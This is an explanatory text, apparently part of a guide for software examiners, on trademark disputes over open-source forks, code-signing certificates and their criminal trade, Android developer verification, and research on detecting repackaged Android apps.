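Unlike cracking groups, people who fork open-source software have permission to alter it, but that permission usually covers only the code. Copyright law governs copying and changing the code, while trademark law governs the names and logos that identify who is responsible for a product. A developer can therefore comply with the copyright licence and still break trademark law by using the original's name for a fork.

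### What the licence leaves out

No common open-source licence gives up the owner's trademark rights, as the lawyer Mitchell points out in *Trademark Undefined Behavior*. The Apache 2.0 licence grants no right to use the owner's product names, except for customary use in describing where the work came from. Version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL) lets authors add a term that withholds trademark rights.

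Stiltpad's developer may therefore copy every line of Heronpad, but she needs permission to call the result "Heronpad". She can still write "based on Heronpad" on her website, because trademark law generally allows people to use a name to refer to the product it belongs to.

The usual test for infringement is *likelihood of confusion*, meaning whether a substantial number of ordinary customers would probably be mistaken about who made the product or whether the trademark's owner approved it. American courts weigh several factors, including how similar the names are, how closely the products compete, how well known the original is, how carefully people choose such products, whether the newcomer meant to mislead and whether anyone has actually been misled. In the European Union, an owner generally doesn't have to prove confusion if both the name and the kind of product are identical.

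Product quality is irrelevant to the test. Mitchell gives the example of Logitech, a computer accessories company, which may put its own brand on a defective mouse. If another company puts that brand on its mice, it causes a trademark problem, "be it junk or gem". The clean program that shares Heronpad's name would therefore infringe just as much as the password stealer.

### Mozilla's rules for Firefox

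Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes unusually specific trademark rules. Anyone may distribute unaltered copies under the Firefox name without asking, as long as they supply the latest version, charge nothing, collect no personal information in the process and don't use the installer to add other software.

Anyone who changes Firefox needs Mozilla's written consent to keep the name. Mozilla counts even very small changes, such as adding a bookmark, changing the default home page or moving a file. Without consent, people may still publish their modified version under a different name.

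An examiner can use a hash to check the rule on unaltered copies. If a file called Firefox doesn't match any of Mozilla's releases, either Mozilla has approved the changes or somebody is using the name without permission. The file may not show which, because the approval may be in a private agreement.

### Firefox, Iceweasel and Firefox again

Debian is a *Linux distribution*, a complete operating system assembled from thousands of separately developed programs. Its volunteers routinely adapt those programs to work together, which brought them into conflict with Mozilla. Willis (2016), in *The end of the Iceweasel Age*, traces the dispute to 2004, when Mozilla's rules for using its logo barred distributors from changing search engines, extensions or the folder layout and required approval for any other modification.

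Debian's packagers, the volunteers who prepare programs for the distribution, could not easily accept this. Debian updates programs through its own package manager, so they had to change how Firefox received updates. They also copied security fixes from new versions of Firefox into the older versions that Debian supported for years. Early in the dispute, Mozilla objected even to those fixes.

The logo caused a separate problem, because its copyright licence prohibited modification and Debian's guidelines require software that users can modify. In *Yet another clarification about Iceweasel*, glandium (2011), who packaged Mozilla's programs for Debian, recalls that Debian used the Firefox name with a plain globe, without the fox. Mozilla didn't want its name beside a different icon, and glandium considered that objection fair.

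Mozilla could have given Debian a special licence. Branden Robinson, then Debian's project leader, argued that this would violate Debian's rule against rights that apply only to Debian, since people who built other systems from Debian would not receive those rights. In February 2006 Mozilla's Mike Connor filed a bug report about the trademark, and Debian responded by renaming its version of Firefox to Iceweasel.

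Willis describes Iceweasel as a rebuilt version of Firefox with minimal changes. An examiner who treated its unfamiliar name as a warning sign would have been wrong throughout the ten years it was in use. The separate name was also accurate, because Debian, not Mozilla, had built the program.

By 2016 Mozilla had released the logo under a free licence and relaxed its trademark guidelines, which now barred only "significant functional changes". It had also introduced versions of Firefox with longer support, which Debian agreed to use. Mozilla's Sylvestre Ledru proposed restoring the original name and said Debian's changes did not harm the browser's quality.

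Debian's Paul Wise objected that the guidelines still didn't make clear how much modification required consent, and that special permission would again break Debian's rule. Stefano Zacchiroli, also of Debian, replied that Mozilla was acknowledging that Debian's existing changes did not violate the trademark policy, not granting a licence. Connor (2016), in *Renaming Iceweasel to Firefox*, agreed that this was not an exception and wrote that Mozilla had "always sought to permit" changes that don't harm users. That account is generous, because Mozilla had once objected to security fixes. Debian went back to the Firefox name that year.

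Mozilla's published list still counts any change to a source file as a modification that requires written consent, but Mozilla is less strict in practice. Debian's Firefox doesn't match the hash of Mozilla's download, but it uses the name with Mozilla's approval. Mozilla extended this approval to Debian-based systems that made the same kind of changes, but the extension didn't cover Ubuntu, which packaged the browser differently. An examiner who finds a modified Firefox therefore has to check who modified it and what Mozilla has said about that distributor.

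### Notepad++ for macOS

Don Ho created Notepad++, a free text editor for Windows, in 2003. In March 2026 Andrey Letov, a developer in New York, began adapting it for Macs. He needed no further permission because Ho had published the source code under version 3 of the GPL. Letov released the first public Mac version on 7 April.

Letov also called the program Notepad++, used the original's chameleon logo and registered a similar web address. The site listed Ho as an author, with a biography, although Ho had not agreed to this. According to Tom's Hardware's *Notepad++ creator threatens legal action over macOS port of open-source app*, the site had a disclaimer stating the port was independent, but visitors had to scroll past the marketing text to find it. Several publications announced the port as an official release.

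Ho responded with a blog post on 1 May. *Trademark violation*, from heise online, quotes his complaint that the site had "already fooled people - including tech media". This is evidence of actual confusion, which is often hard to find in trademark disputes. Ho also said he couldn't promise the port was free of malware and had no time to review it. He had particular reason to worry about his program's reputation because he had disclosed in February that attackers had hijacked its updater. But he didn't object to the port itself and was happy to see a Mac version.

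The two then disagreed over how soon Letov had to change the name. MacTechNews' *Notepad++* (2026) reports that Letov had written to Ho weeks earlier, and that Ho admitted he hadn't replied. Letov now removed Ho from the authors' page and asked for a couple of weeks to choose a new name. Ho refused to wait and complained to Cloudflare, which provides network services to websites. He reported the site for phishing and impersonation, according to Neowin's *Notepad++ creator issues warning to users about an "unauthorized" macOS fork*. Neowin also found that Letov's site still falsely credited Ho with writing a plugin.

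Letov then announced a new name "in coordination with Don Ho". Ho told The Register, a technology news site, that there was no coordination. MacRumors' *Notepad++ Creator Calls Out 'Fake' Mac App Over Trademark Violation* still repeated the claim in its own words. A publisher's claim that the original project approves of a copy is therefore weak evidence until the project confirms it.

The port became Nextpad++, with a frog as its logo. MacRumors' *Notepad++ Mac Port Renamed Nextpad++ After Trademark Row* (2026) reported on 13 May that the dispute was over and that the site now clearly described the app as an independent port. Nextpad++ still credits Ho as the original author, as an honest fork should, but no longer suggests that he works on it.

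None of these reports found malware in the port. MacTrast's *It Took 20 Years, But Notepad++ is FInally Available for the Mac* repeats the developer's statement that the source was public, that the app collected no data and that Apple had notarised it, meaning Apple had scanned it for known malware. The new name corrected what users were told about the program's origin but didn't make the program safer. For a short time, the renamed site still distributed the app under its old name.

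Ho had already seen a disclaimer fail to prevent confusion. In Notepad++'s *Help us to take down the parasite website* (2024), he complained about a lookalike site full of malicious advertisements. Some users took it for the real site even though it called itself an "unofficial fan website".

### OBS Studio and Fedora

In early 2025 the developers of OBS Studio, a recording program, threatened legal action against the Linux distribution Fedora. The developers already published an official package in Flatpak, a format that works on many Linux systems, through a catalogue called Flathub. Fedora had built its own Flatpak of OBS Studio and published it under the same name.

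Fedora's version of OBS was faulty, and its users blamed the OBS project. In the Fedora issue *Deprioritize or remove Fedora Flatpaks, and prioritize Flathub in GNOME Software*, catanzaro explained that Fedora's software store offered Fedora's Flatpaks ahead of Flathub's, and that most users didn't realise their copy came from Fedora.

Joel Bethke of OBS first asked Fedora to remove the package or label it clearly as a third-party version. According to GamingOnLinux's *Fedora threatened with legal action from OBS Studio* (2025), the request failed, and on 12 February Bethke called the package a "hostile fork". He gave Fedora until 21 February to remove the OBS name and logo.

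The two sides met before the deadline, and OBS dropped the demand. GamingOnLinux's *The OBS Studio versus Fedora drama seems to have calmed down* (2025) quotes Bethke's two main complaints, a fault in Qt (the toolkit OBS uses to draw its windows) and users not knowing where to report bugs. An update would fix the Qt fault, and heise online's *After threats of legal action* says Fedora would make it clearer where to report bugs in the longer term.

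Neither complaint was about malware, and the official package wasn't clearly more secure. A reader's comment below GamingOnLinux's first report quotes a notice that OBS's own Flatpak relied on shared components that no longer received security updates. An OBS developer had replied that the team would update them after checking that the new ones didn't break the program. Fedora moved to newer components and shipped a package with the fault.

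Fedora's package carried the same name before, during and after the dispute, and a user looking at the software store could not have seen whether OBS objected.

### When owners turn trademarks on honest forks

The OBS dispute alarmed some free-software developers. In *This is not a good trend*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, intelfx (2025) objected that projects were using trademarks and legal threats to control how others packaged free software. Another reader, bgilbert, added that the freedom to change a program must include the freedom to ship a broken version, because otherwise nobody could safely ship an improved one, such as one without features that work against its users.

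Others replied that trademarks exist for cases like this, where someone distributes a faulty version and the original developers get blamed. They also noted that free-software licences may include renaming rules. On this view, a forker who has to rename a program can't use the original's reputation but keeps all of its code.

Renaming can be a lot of work, though. A program's name may appear in translations, screenshots and help pages. Mitchell points out that developers also build names into functions and network messages that other programs rely on, so changing a name can break compatibility. If every project demanded a new name after every small patch, distributions might spend much of their volunteers' time on renaming, and users would struggle to find familiar programs.

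Owners sometimes claim they must challenge every use of their name or lose the trademark. Mitchell agrees that they must keep some control over the trademark but calls the stronger claim lazy or "mere cover for aggression". Many uses, such as Stiltpad's "based on Heronpad", are legal without permission.

The case for enforcement is strongest if users are actually misled and the owner asks only for a new name or a clear label. Ho's demand and Bethke's original request both fit that description. Mozilla's early objection to Debian's security fixes is harder to defend, because it pressured packagers to leave known flaws in place. A competing fork can survive enforcement, as OpenSearch did. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, created it by forking the search program Elasticsearch, and Elastic, the company behind the original, sued over how AWS presented the fork to customers. Under the settlement,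 AWS kept the fork but had to use the Elasticsearch name less and its own name more.

### What a name can tell an examiner

A name check is good at finding false claims of origin. The fake VLC packages and the clean Heronpad namesake would both fail it, and the examiner wouldn't need to open either file. A trademark owner can also ask a web host to remove a lookalike without first proving that it contains malware. But the check gives the wrong answer about safety in two of these four cases:

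| Copy | False claim of origin? | Hidden harmful function? |
|---|---|---|
| Fake VLC package | Yes | Yes |
| Notepad++ for Mac, April 2026 | Yes | None reported |
| Nextpad++ | No | None reported |
| Stiltpad with a hidden password stealer | No | Yes |

A shared name is also stronger evidence of a connection between two programs when the name is distinctive. Two unrelated developers could easily both call a program "Photo Resizer", and it's possible that neither has a trademark in such a plain description. They are much less likely to choose "Heronpad" independently. Trademark rights are also national, so the same program's name may infringe in France but be lawful elsewhere.

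To check a claim of approval, an examiner can look for a link to the copy on the upstream project's site or ask its developers. If they say they have nothing to do with the copy, the claim is false, regardless of whether the name infringes a trademark. If the publisher does not claim approval, checking the name will reveal little more, because a criminal can invent a new name, credit the original developers correctly and hide a password stealer in the program without infringing anyone's trademark.

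## Checking the signature: what a verified publisher identity proves

Anyone can type a false name into an installer. But to sign a program under that name with a signature that Windows or macOS accepts, a publisher first has to convince another organisation that the name is theirs. On macOS that organisation is Apple, and on Windows it is usually a *certificate authority* (CA), which checks identities and issues certificates.

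### From the authority to the file

Suppose Stiltpad's developer wants to sign her Windows installer:

1. She generates a pair of keys and sends the public key to a CA, along with documents that prove her identity.
2. The CA checks the documents and issues a certificate containing her name, her public key and an expiry date. The CA signs the certificate with its own private key.
3. She signs the installer with her private key and attaches the certificate.
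4. A user's computer, which already holds a list of trusted CAs, checks the CA's signature on the certificate. It then uses the public key in the certificate to check her signature on the installer.

If somebody makes a certificate in her name without going through a trusted CA, the computer rejects the certificate.

Apple runs the whole certificate chain for Mac programs that developers distribute outside its App Store. Its root certificate signs an intermediate one, which signs each developer's "Developer ID" certificate. *MALET & Katalina* (Attigah and Igbe, 2026) notes that every Developer ID certificate also contains a Team ID, a code Apple assigns to the developer's account. Investigators can use the Team ID to connect files signed from the same account.

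Certificates expire, but people keep old installers for years. Developers therefore often ask a time-stamping authority to certify when they signed a file. The computer can then check that the certificate was valid on that date and keep accepting the file after the certificate expires.

A CA can also *revoke* a certificate, which means withdrawing it early. Industry guidelines adopted in 2016 require a CA to investigate and revoke promptly when someone reports that a certificate was used to sign malware. Each revocation has a date, and Windows may still accept files timestamped before then. To prevent this, a CA can backdate the revocation to the day it issued the certificate.

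### What the user sees

When a Windows program asks for administrator rights, the prompt shows the publisher's verified name or labels the publisher as unknown. Windows SmartScreen also scores the reputation of downloaded files and the certificates used to sign them. *Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) explains that a valid signature didn't prevent a SmartScreen warning if both the program and the certificate were new. Extended Validation (EV) certificates, which cost more and require a stricter identity check, started with a good reputation.

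A new certificate could therefore trigger a warning even for an honest developer, and a criminal could avoid the warning by signing harmless programs first. An online shop that sold certificates to criminals estimated that those programs needed 2,000 to 3,000 installations before the warnings stopped.

macOS marks downloaded apps as quarantined. Before one first runs, Gatekeeper checks its signature and looks for the ticket that Apple issues when an app passes its automatic notarisation scan. Gatekeeper blocks apps that fail these checks, but users can override it, and malware makers often give them a reason to. The password stealer AMOS, for example, has posed as cracked software. Once running, AMOS copies itself to a hidden folder and removes the quarantine mark from the copy, so Gatekeeper doesn't check it.

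Notarisation can also miss malware. Attigah and Igbe describe a password stealer that Apple notarised on 15 July 2025. It first appeared on VirusTotal six weeks later, on the morning of 26 August, and Apple revoked the stealer's certificate that evening. Until then, anyone who downloaded it would probably have seen no prominent warning. By late September, 19 antivirus products had flagged it.

### The trade in certificates

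Criminals who want to sign malware need a certificate in someone else's name. A study of malware from 2003 to 2014 found that criminals had mostly stolen keys from legitimate companies. Kozák and colleagues found that by 2017 many were buying new certificates instead.

The researchers searched 28 forums, several marketplaces and dozens of websites, and found four leading sellers. Most standard certificates cost between $350 and $500, and EV certificates cost up to $3,000. One seller charged $400 for an ordinary certificate and $800 for one that already had a good SmartScreen reputation. Another seller opened an online shop, and the researchers checked its stock every five minutes for 104 days. It sold 41 certificates for a total of $16,150.

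All four sellers claimed their certificates came straight from a CA. To test this, Kozák and colleagues collected 14,221 validly signed malware samples, which carried 1,163 different certificates. They used timestamps to date the first known abuse of 603 of these certificates. About 45% of the 603 had signed malware within a month of being issued. Certificates were usually valid for one to three years, so if thieves had stolen them at random times during that period, no more than about a twelfth would have been abused within the first month.

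The researchers also found indirect evidence connecting the shop to actual malware. New certificates from a CA called Thawte appeared in its stock on 9 of the 104 days, or 8.7%. The seller had said that all its certificates named British publishers. In the malware collection, the researchers found five certificates that Thawte had issued to British publishers during the same period, and all five were issued on those nine days. The probability of this happening by chance is 0.087 to the fifth power, or about one in 200,000.

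The five publishers were listed in the British company register. All were young, some only about a month old when they got their certificates, and none seemed to be mainly a software business. The sellers may have set them up as shell companies or impersonated existing companies. Either way, the CA had probably checked the name against a genuine register.

Kozák and colleagues also looked for services that would sign a customer's malware without handing over the certificate. Earlier reports had mentioned such services, but the researchers found none.

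### Fox Tempest

By 2025 one such service was running on Microsoft's own infrastructure. Microsoft calls the group behind it Fox Tempest and says the group had been selling signatures since at least May 2025 through a website called SignSpace. Customers uploaded malicious files and got them back signed.

The group obtained its certificates from Artifact Signing, a Microsoft service that lets developers sign programs through the Azure cloud. Applicants must pass an identity check. Microsoft thinks the group very likely used stolen identities of people or companies in the United States and Canada. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* also mentions fabricated identities. The group set up hundreds of Azure accounts and created more than 1,000 certificates.

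Each certificate was valid for only 72 hours. This limits how long a criminal can sign new files with it, but not how long those files work. If the signer adds a timestamp, Windows can accept the file long after the certificate expires, so it makes sense to revoke even an expired certificate.

Customers filled in a Google form, written in English and Russian, and chose a plan for $5,000, $7,500 or $9,000. Those who paid more moved up the queue. In February 2026 the group began giving customers access to ready-made virtual machines (computers simulated on a rented server), where they could upload files and collect signed versions.

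One customer was Vanilla Tempest, a ransomware group that used the service from as early as June 2025. Its attack worked like this:

1. Vanilla Tempest made a trojanized installer for Microsoft Teams, and Fox Tempest signed it.
2. Vanilla Tempest bought ads that led people searching for Teams to a fake download page.
3. The victim ran MSTeamsSetup.exe, which installed Oyster, a backdoor that gave the attackers lasting remote access.
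4. In some cases the attackers then installed Rhysida, which encrypts and steals a victim's files for ransom.

The signature's details might have fooled even a careful user. Microsoft published one of the group's certificates, which lists the issuer as "Microsoft ID Verified CS EOC CA 01". The issuer is the authority that checked the publisher's identity, and the publisher's own name is in a separate field, usually called the subject. A genuine Teams installer lists Microsoft as the publisher, so anyone checking the signature has to compare the subject, not the issuer, with the expected publisher.

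Microsoft had been tracking Fox Tempest since September 2025 and eventually revoked more than 1,000 of the group's certificates. In May 2026, Microsoft announced a lawsuit in New York, seized the SignSpace domain and took hundreds of the virtual machines offline. The group then tried to move its customers to another signing service.

Nearly all of this comes from Microsoft, which also ran the service that the group abused. Microsoft says the signed malware infected thousands of machines, but not how many files were signed or how much the signatures helped. The prices are fairly good evidence that the signatures did help, because criminals who could have distributed unsigned malware for nothing paid at least $5,000, about ten times what a standard certificate had cost in 2017. The higher price may also mean that identity checks had become harder to pass, although a signing plan and a certificate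 aren't quite the same product.

### How much a signature should change an examiner's mind

Most Mac malware isn't signed. Of the 44,804 malicious Mac program files that Attigah and Igbe collected, 93.0% were unsigned, 2,869 (6.4%) had a signature backed by a trusted authority, and 280 had certificates that their makers had issued to themselves. They included a file from VirusTotal only if at least five antivirus products flagged it.

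Suppose that 1% of the files an examiner sees are malicious, that 7% of malicious files are signed, and that 90% of honest ones are. Out of 10,000 files:

| | Signed | Unsigned | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8,910 | 990 | 9,900 |
| Malicious | 7 | 93 | 100 |
| Share that is malicious | 0.08% | 8.6% | 1% |

An unsigned file is about 100 times as likely to be malicious as a signed one. A missing signature is therefore much stronger evidence than a working program, which barely changed the odds in the earlier example. Even so, more than 91% of the unsigned files are legitimate, so an examiner who blocked them all would block 990 legitimate files to stop 93 malicious ones.

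The result depends on attackers signing less often than honest publishers do. If attackers also signed 90% of their files, 90 of the 9,000 signed files and 10 of the 1,000 unsigned files would be malicious. Both shares are 1%, so the signature would provide no information. An examiner shouldn't apply the 7% to a Teams installer found through an ad, because groups like Vanilla Tempest pay specifically to have such files signed.

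The 7% is also less reliable than it looks. Two malware families, AMOS and EvilQuest, account for 59% of the malicious files, and each file counts once whether it infected one Mac or 10,000. The collection contains only malware that antivirus products recognise, so if a signature helps malware escape detection, signed malware will be underrepresented.

The 90% is an assumption, and the study's data can't provide a measured figure to replace it. Attigah and Igbe labelled 25,835 files as very probably benign, partly because a trusted authority had signed them or Apple had notarised them. That group would therefore consist largely of signed files however often honest developers sign their software. In the larger set of 44,457 files that no antivirus product flagged, 84.9% had a trusted signature. But the benign files came mainly from macOS itself, which Apple signs. The larger set also probably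 contains some malware, since the researchers found 2,890 unflagged files in groups that shared their code structure with known malware.

### How long a bad certificate lasts

Of the 2,869 malicious files with a trusted signature, 816 (28.4%) had certificates that had been revoked by the time of the study, compared with 1.5% of unflagged files with a trusted signature. A revoked certificate is therefore a strong warning sign, but an unrevoked one is much weaker reassurance, since more than 70% of the signed malware had one.

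Attigah and Igbe found that the median time from issue to revocation was one day, but the mean was 161 days and the slowest tenth took at least 576 days. A one-day median would be very fast if the dates show when Apple acted. However, some CAs backdate revocations, and if Apple does too, that could explain the short median.

According to the paper's summary, some certificates remained valid for more than 700 days after public detection. One certificate clearly fits if "detection" means a file's first appearance on VirusTotal. Apple issued it in 2013 and revoked it in January 2025, 3,537 days after a malicious file signed with it appeared there in May 2015.

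The paper's more prominent example, a certificate connected to North Korea's Lazarus hacking group, lasted 721 days, but that counts from the date of issue. A file signed with it was on VirusTotal for about 15 months before any antivirus product flagged it. Attigah and Igbe argue that Apple could revoke certificates sooner if it made more use of antivirus detections. That would probably help in many cases, but here Apple revoked the certificate a week before the first antivirus product flagged the file.

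Even a fraudulent certificate can help investigators. Attigah and Igbe found the same Team IDs on several malicious files attributed to Lazarus, so one identified file can lead to others. Criminals can make this harder by varying the publisher name. Kozák and colleagues found that 37% of the publisher names in their collection had at least one near-duplicate, often differing only in punctuation or the abbreviation for "limited company". They suggested that a CA revoking one certificate should also check similar names.

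### Should every Android developer have to prove who they are?

Android requires a signature on every app, but developers can generate their own keys without proving their identity. The phone uses the signature mainly to check that an update comes from the same key holder as the installed app. Google is now adding an identity check, including for apps from outside its Google Play store.

Google (2025) originally planned to require that, from September 2026, any app installed on a certified device in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore or Thailand come from a verified developer. Certified devices are those that Google has approved to run its apps and services. To register, developers generally have to pay a fee, upload government identification and list their apps and signing keys.

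Google later softened the plan. In June 2026, its *Android developer verification* limited the first stage to apps from participating stores. It also described accounts for students and hobbyists, who can share an app with up to 20 devices without paying or showing identification. People can still install unregistered apps from a connected computer or through an "advanced flow" on the phone. According to the campaign site Keep Android Open, this flow has nine steps, including a restart and a 24-hour wait.

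Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Android Dev Verification Amid Openness Debate* reports that Google wants to reduce scams in which someone persuades the victim to install malware. The day-long wait is meant to help, because a scammer on the phone may be able to talk a frightened person through nine steps but would find it harder to keep up the pressure for that long.

daily.dev's *Android developer verification* reports Google's claim that malware is 90 times more common in apps from outside Google Play than in apps on it. That is a good reason to be careful with outside downloads, but it doesn't isolate the effect of identity checks, because Google also scans and reviews the apps on Google Play.

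The main opponent is F-Droid, a catalogue of free and open-source Android apps. Its volunteers review each app's source code and build the app themselves, so they check what a program does rather than who wrote it. F-Droid says it can't force the developers of thousands of apps to register. It also refuses to register the apps' identifiers for them, because this would take over the developers' exclusive right to distribute their apps. In 2025 it warned that the original plan would end F-Droid. Google has since published a guide to registering apps from open-source catalogues, but somebody still has to register them.

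F-Droid also doubts that the scheme will do much against malware. Google's Play Protect scanner already disables known malware on phones, wherever it came from. F-Droid's *What We Talk About When We Talk About Malware* argues that verification can at most slow down known offenders, who would need a new account after Google closed the old one. It also objects that Google's terms let the company cut off developers for distributing "malware" but don't define the word. F-Droid fears that Google, which earns much of its money from advertising, could apply the word to ad blockers. By July 2026 more than 70 organisations, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union, had signed an open letter against the scheme.

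The point about known offenders is fair, but slowing them down could help a lot if a small number of people produce most of the malware. Fox Tempest is evidence for both sides, because it passed Microsoft's identity check hundreds of times but had to keep finding new identities, and its customers had to pay thousands of dollars.

The rules took effect in the four countries on 30 September 2026 (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google will expand the scheme worldwide from January 2027 and eventually apply it to every source of apps, with an exception for "power users". Two months in four countries is too short a time to tell whether the scheme reduces malware.

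The requirement may also burden some honest developers more than criminals. A criminal can register with a stolen identity, as Fox Tempest's operators probably did. But a developer who needs to stay anonymous, perhaps because their country punishes people for writing privacy tools, would have to give Google a real name or ask users to go through the advanced flow.

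## Comparing the copy with the original: research on repackaged Android apps

A signature can show that a copy came from someone other than upstream, but it doesn't show what that person changed. To find out, an examiner has to compare the copy with the original. Researchers have done a lot of this work on Android apps, because anyone can take apart, alter and reassemble a finished app without its source code.

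### Taking an app apart

An Android app comes as an APK file, which is a ZIP archive under another name. Torka and Albayrak (2024), in *Android App Feature Extraction*, describe what is inside. A *manifest* states the app's name, version and permissions, meaning what it may use, such as the camera or the contact list. DEX files hold the compiled code. The archive also contains images, screen layouts and the developer's signature. Changing an app takes four steps:

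1. A tool such as Apktool unpacks the archive and translates the DEX code into smali, a notation that people can read.
2. Someone edits the code, the manifest or the images.
3. The tool packs everything into a new APK.
4. The editor signs the APK with their own key, since Android requires a signature.

In the last step, an editor who doesn't have upstream's private key has to sign the altered app with a different key, so the copy carries a different certificate. Android's update check catches this only on phones that already have the genuine app.

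Android developers issue their own certificates, as Hageman (2023) notes, so the new certificate on a copy is little help in identifying who made it. It doesn't show bad intent either, because F-Droid signs most of the apps it builds with its own keys, and these legitimate rebuilds also fail the certificate comparison.

### What to compare

An ordinary hash can't measure how alike two apps are. *Rebooting Research on Detecting Repackaged Android Apps* (Li, Bissyandé and Klein, 2018) reviews 57 approaches published by the end of 2017. Most calculate a similarity score, and they differ mainly in which parts of the apps they compare.

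One solution is to fingerprint small pieces of code. JuxtApp cuts each app's code into short overlapping runs of instructions and checks how many runs two apps share. With runs of three, the instructions A B C D E give ABC, BCD and CDE. Renaming variables makes no difference, because the runs contain only types of instruction. But a copier can make a copy look like a new app by inserting enough useless instructions. Inserting X after C, for example, changes the runs to ABC, BCX, CXD and XDE, so only one of the original three survives.

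DNADroid instead compares *dependency graphs*, in which each instruction is a point and an arrow runs from any instruction that produces a value to those that use it. The useless X produces nothing that the other instructions need, so the original arrows stay in place. Large graphs take a lot of computing to match, and very small ones often match by accident. A copier can also hide connections by selecting which code to call only while the app is running. Encrypting the code and decrypting it only when the app starts defeats any tool that reads just the stored file.

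A copier who scrambles an app's code may still want the app to look the same. ViewDroid therefore compares how an app's screens lead to one another, while FSquaDRA compares fingerprints of images, layouts and other resource files. Scrambling the code doesn't affect FSquaDRA because it doesn't analyze code. But copiers can defeat FSquaDRA by slightly changing every image, and two legitimate apps built from the same template may look like copies.

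Other researchers look for the boundary between the host app and the added code. Attackers often attach a ready-made module to a popular app, with few connections between the two. DR-Droid splits an app into parts that are loosely connected to each other and checks each part for features typical of malware. It doesn't need the original, which may be in a different store. However, legitimate advertising libraries are often loosely connected to the rest of the app too, and a patient attacker can insert new code into the host's existing functions.

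Libraries cause trouble for most of these methods. Two unrelated games may look related because they consist largely of the same advertising code, and a copy may look unrelated to the original if someone has replaced a large library. Researchers often remove known libraries before comparing apps, but no list of them is complete. Li and colleagues also warn that attackers may hide malicious code inside a library, so removing the library could remove the evidence.

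### The RePack benchmark

Researchers had reported detection rates of up to 100%, mostly on collections that nobody else could examine. Only 7 of the 57 publications had made a tool available. Li and colleagues therefore built a public benchmark called RePack. They counted two apps as a repackaging pair if at least 80% of their code matched and different developers had signed them.

The researchers took the apps from AndroZoo, a research archive that then held more than five million apps from Google Play, alternative stores such as AppChina, and F-Droid. Comparing every app with every other wasn't practical. The roughly three million apps on Google Play alone form 4.5 trillion pairs, and at a millisecond per pair, 100 parallel threads would need about 17 months. So the researchers grouped apps with similar class names and permissions, then compared apps only within each group. This still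 took about a month.

The researchers found 15,297 copies of 2,776 originals. One Google Play app also appeared signed with 176 other certificates. In each pair, they treated the app with the earlier creation date as the original, but they acknowledge that a copier can fake the date and that the supposed original may itself be a copy. As with shared commits on GitHub, a match between two apps doesn't show which came first.

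Li and colleagues ran 100 randomly chosen pairs of apps side by side. In 89 pairs, the screens were the same or similar. The other 11 pairs looked too different to confirm, although the paper later describes all 100 as true pairs.

They then tested three existing tools, again with a threshold of 80%. On the 8,078 pairs that all three could process, AndroGuard, which compares code, recognised 86%, and FSquaDRA, which compares resource files, recognised only 11%. SimiDroid missed 7 of the 11,255 pairs it could process. But SimiDroid compares apps method by method (a *method* is a named block of code that performs one task), and Li and colleagues, who also wrote SimiDroid, had selected the pairs in much the same way. Its result is therefore weak evidence that it would find copies selected by another standard. FSquaDRA's result is more informative, because it suggests that people who keep an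 app's code often change its resource files.

The benchmark can't be used to measure how often a tool would wrongly flag a legitimate app, because it contains only pairs that the researchers assumed to be genuine matches. As in the earlier figures for rare malicious forks, that error rate matters a great deal when most apps are legitimate.

### A high score with a large addition

Suppose Heronpad has an Android version with 1,000 methods. A copy keeps 980 of them unchanged, alters 20, deletes none and adds 150. RePack's score is the larger of two fractions:

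- Unchanged methods divided by unchanged, altered and deleted ones: 980 / 1,000 = 0.98. This is the share of the original that survives in the copy.
- Unchanged methods divided by unchanged, altered and added ones: 980 / 1,150 = 0.85. This is the share of the copy that comes from the original.

The score is therefore 0.98. The Jaccard index, the most common measure in the 57 publications, divides the number of items two apps share by the number that appear in either app. The 20 altered methods count twice in the denominator, once for each version, so the index is 980 / 1,170, or 0.84.

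Both results are above 80%, even though the copy contains 150 new methods, easily enough for a password stealer. RePack's score would still be 0.98 if the copy contained 10,000 new methods, because the first fraction leaves additions out. Ignoring additions makes sense for finding copies, since nobody can hide a stolen app by adding code to it, but the score therefore can't measure how much someone has added.

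Suppose two people each make a copy with these numbers, adding 150 methods and altering the same 20 existing ones to call them. Stiltpad's developer is adding her spelling checker, and a stranger is adding code that steals passwords. The two copies get identical scores, and neither has upstream's signature. To tell them apart, someone has to inspect the 170 new or altered methods, though the comparison lets them skip the other 980.

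Antivirus labels suggest that RePack contains both kinds of copy. Li and colleagues assigned 5,960 of the copies, or 39%, to a known malware or adware family. They accepted a detection by a single antivirus product, so some of those labels are probably wrong. Some of the remaining 61% may also be malware that no product recognised.

### How common are altered apps?

Estimates of how many Android apps are repackaged vary widely, and the two given here are out of date. *Scaling Up* (2025), a study of malware classification, cites earlier reports that about 25% of Google Play's content was repackaged. The copies in RePack make up about 0.3% of the apps then in AndroZoo. RePack could include a copy only if the archive also held the original, and its builders wanted clear examples rather than a full count.

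More recent measurements cover narrower groups of apps. In *ModZoo*, Saavedra, Dutta and colleagues (2024) collected 146,162 apps in late 2022 from 13 markets that specialise in "modded" apps, which typically offer game cheats or paid features for free. They matched most of the apps with Google Play versions in AndroZoo. About 90% differed from the official app in some way. The paper gives the share with altered code as 68% in one place and 75% in another.

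In VirusTotal data, 8.6% of the apps with altered code were marked as malicious, compared with 0.5% of those with unaltered code and 0.9% of the matching apps still on Google Play. The modding itself may have triggered some of the detections, as happens with cracked Windows programs. The most common label, "andreed", resembles the name of one of the markets, Androeed, so antivirus products may partly be recognising that market's usual additions.

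The markets' labels were unreliable. Of the apps that Androeed presented as unmodified, only 6.5% were identical to the Google Play version. *App-solutely Modded*, a follow-up survey of market operators and developers, found that the operators do little or no security testing.

### Reading the difference

Many alterations take money from the original developer without attacking the user. Advertising networks pay whoever owns the identifier inside an app, so a copier can replace the developer's identifier with their own and collect the revenue. Saavedra and colleagues found changed identifiers in about 21% of the modded apps that contained advertising identifiers. Such a copy may score almost 100% on similarity, even though the few changed characters are the reason someone made it. By contrast, 2.9% of the modded apps had lost all their advertising libraries, and these apps usually requested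 fewer permissions than the originals.

Permissions are a quick first check because the manifest lists them. Among apps with altered code, 6.4% of the malicious ones had added camera access, compared with about 1.5% overall. But only a small minority of these apps were malicious, so most of those that added camera access were not marked as malicious. A modder may also need a new permission for an advertised feature.

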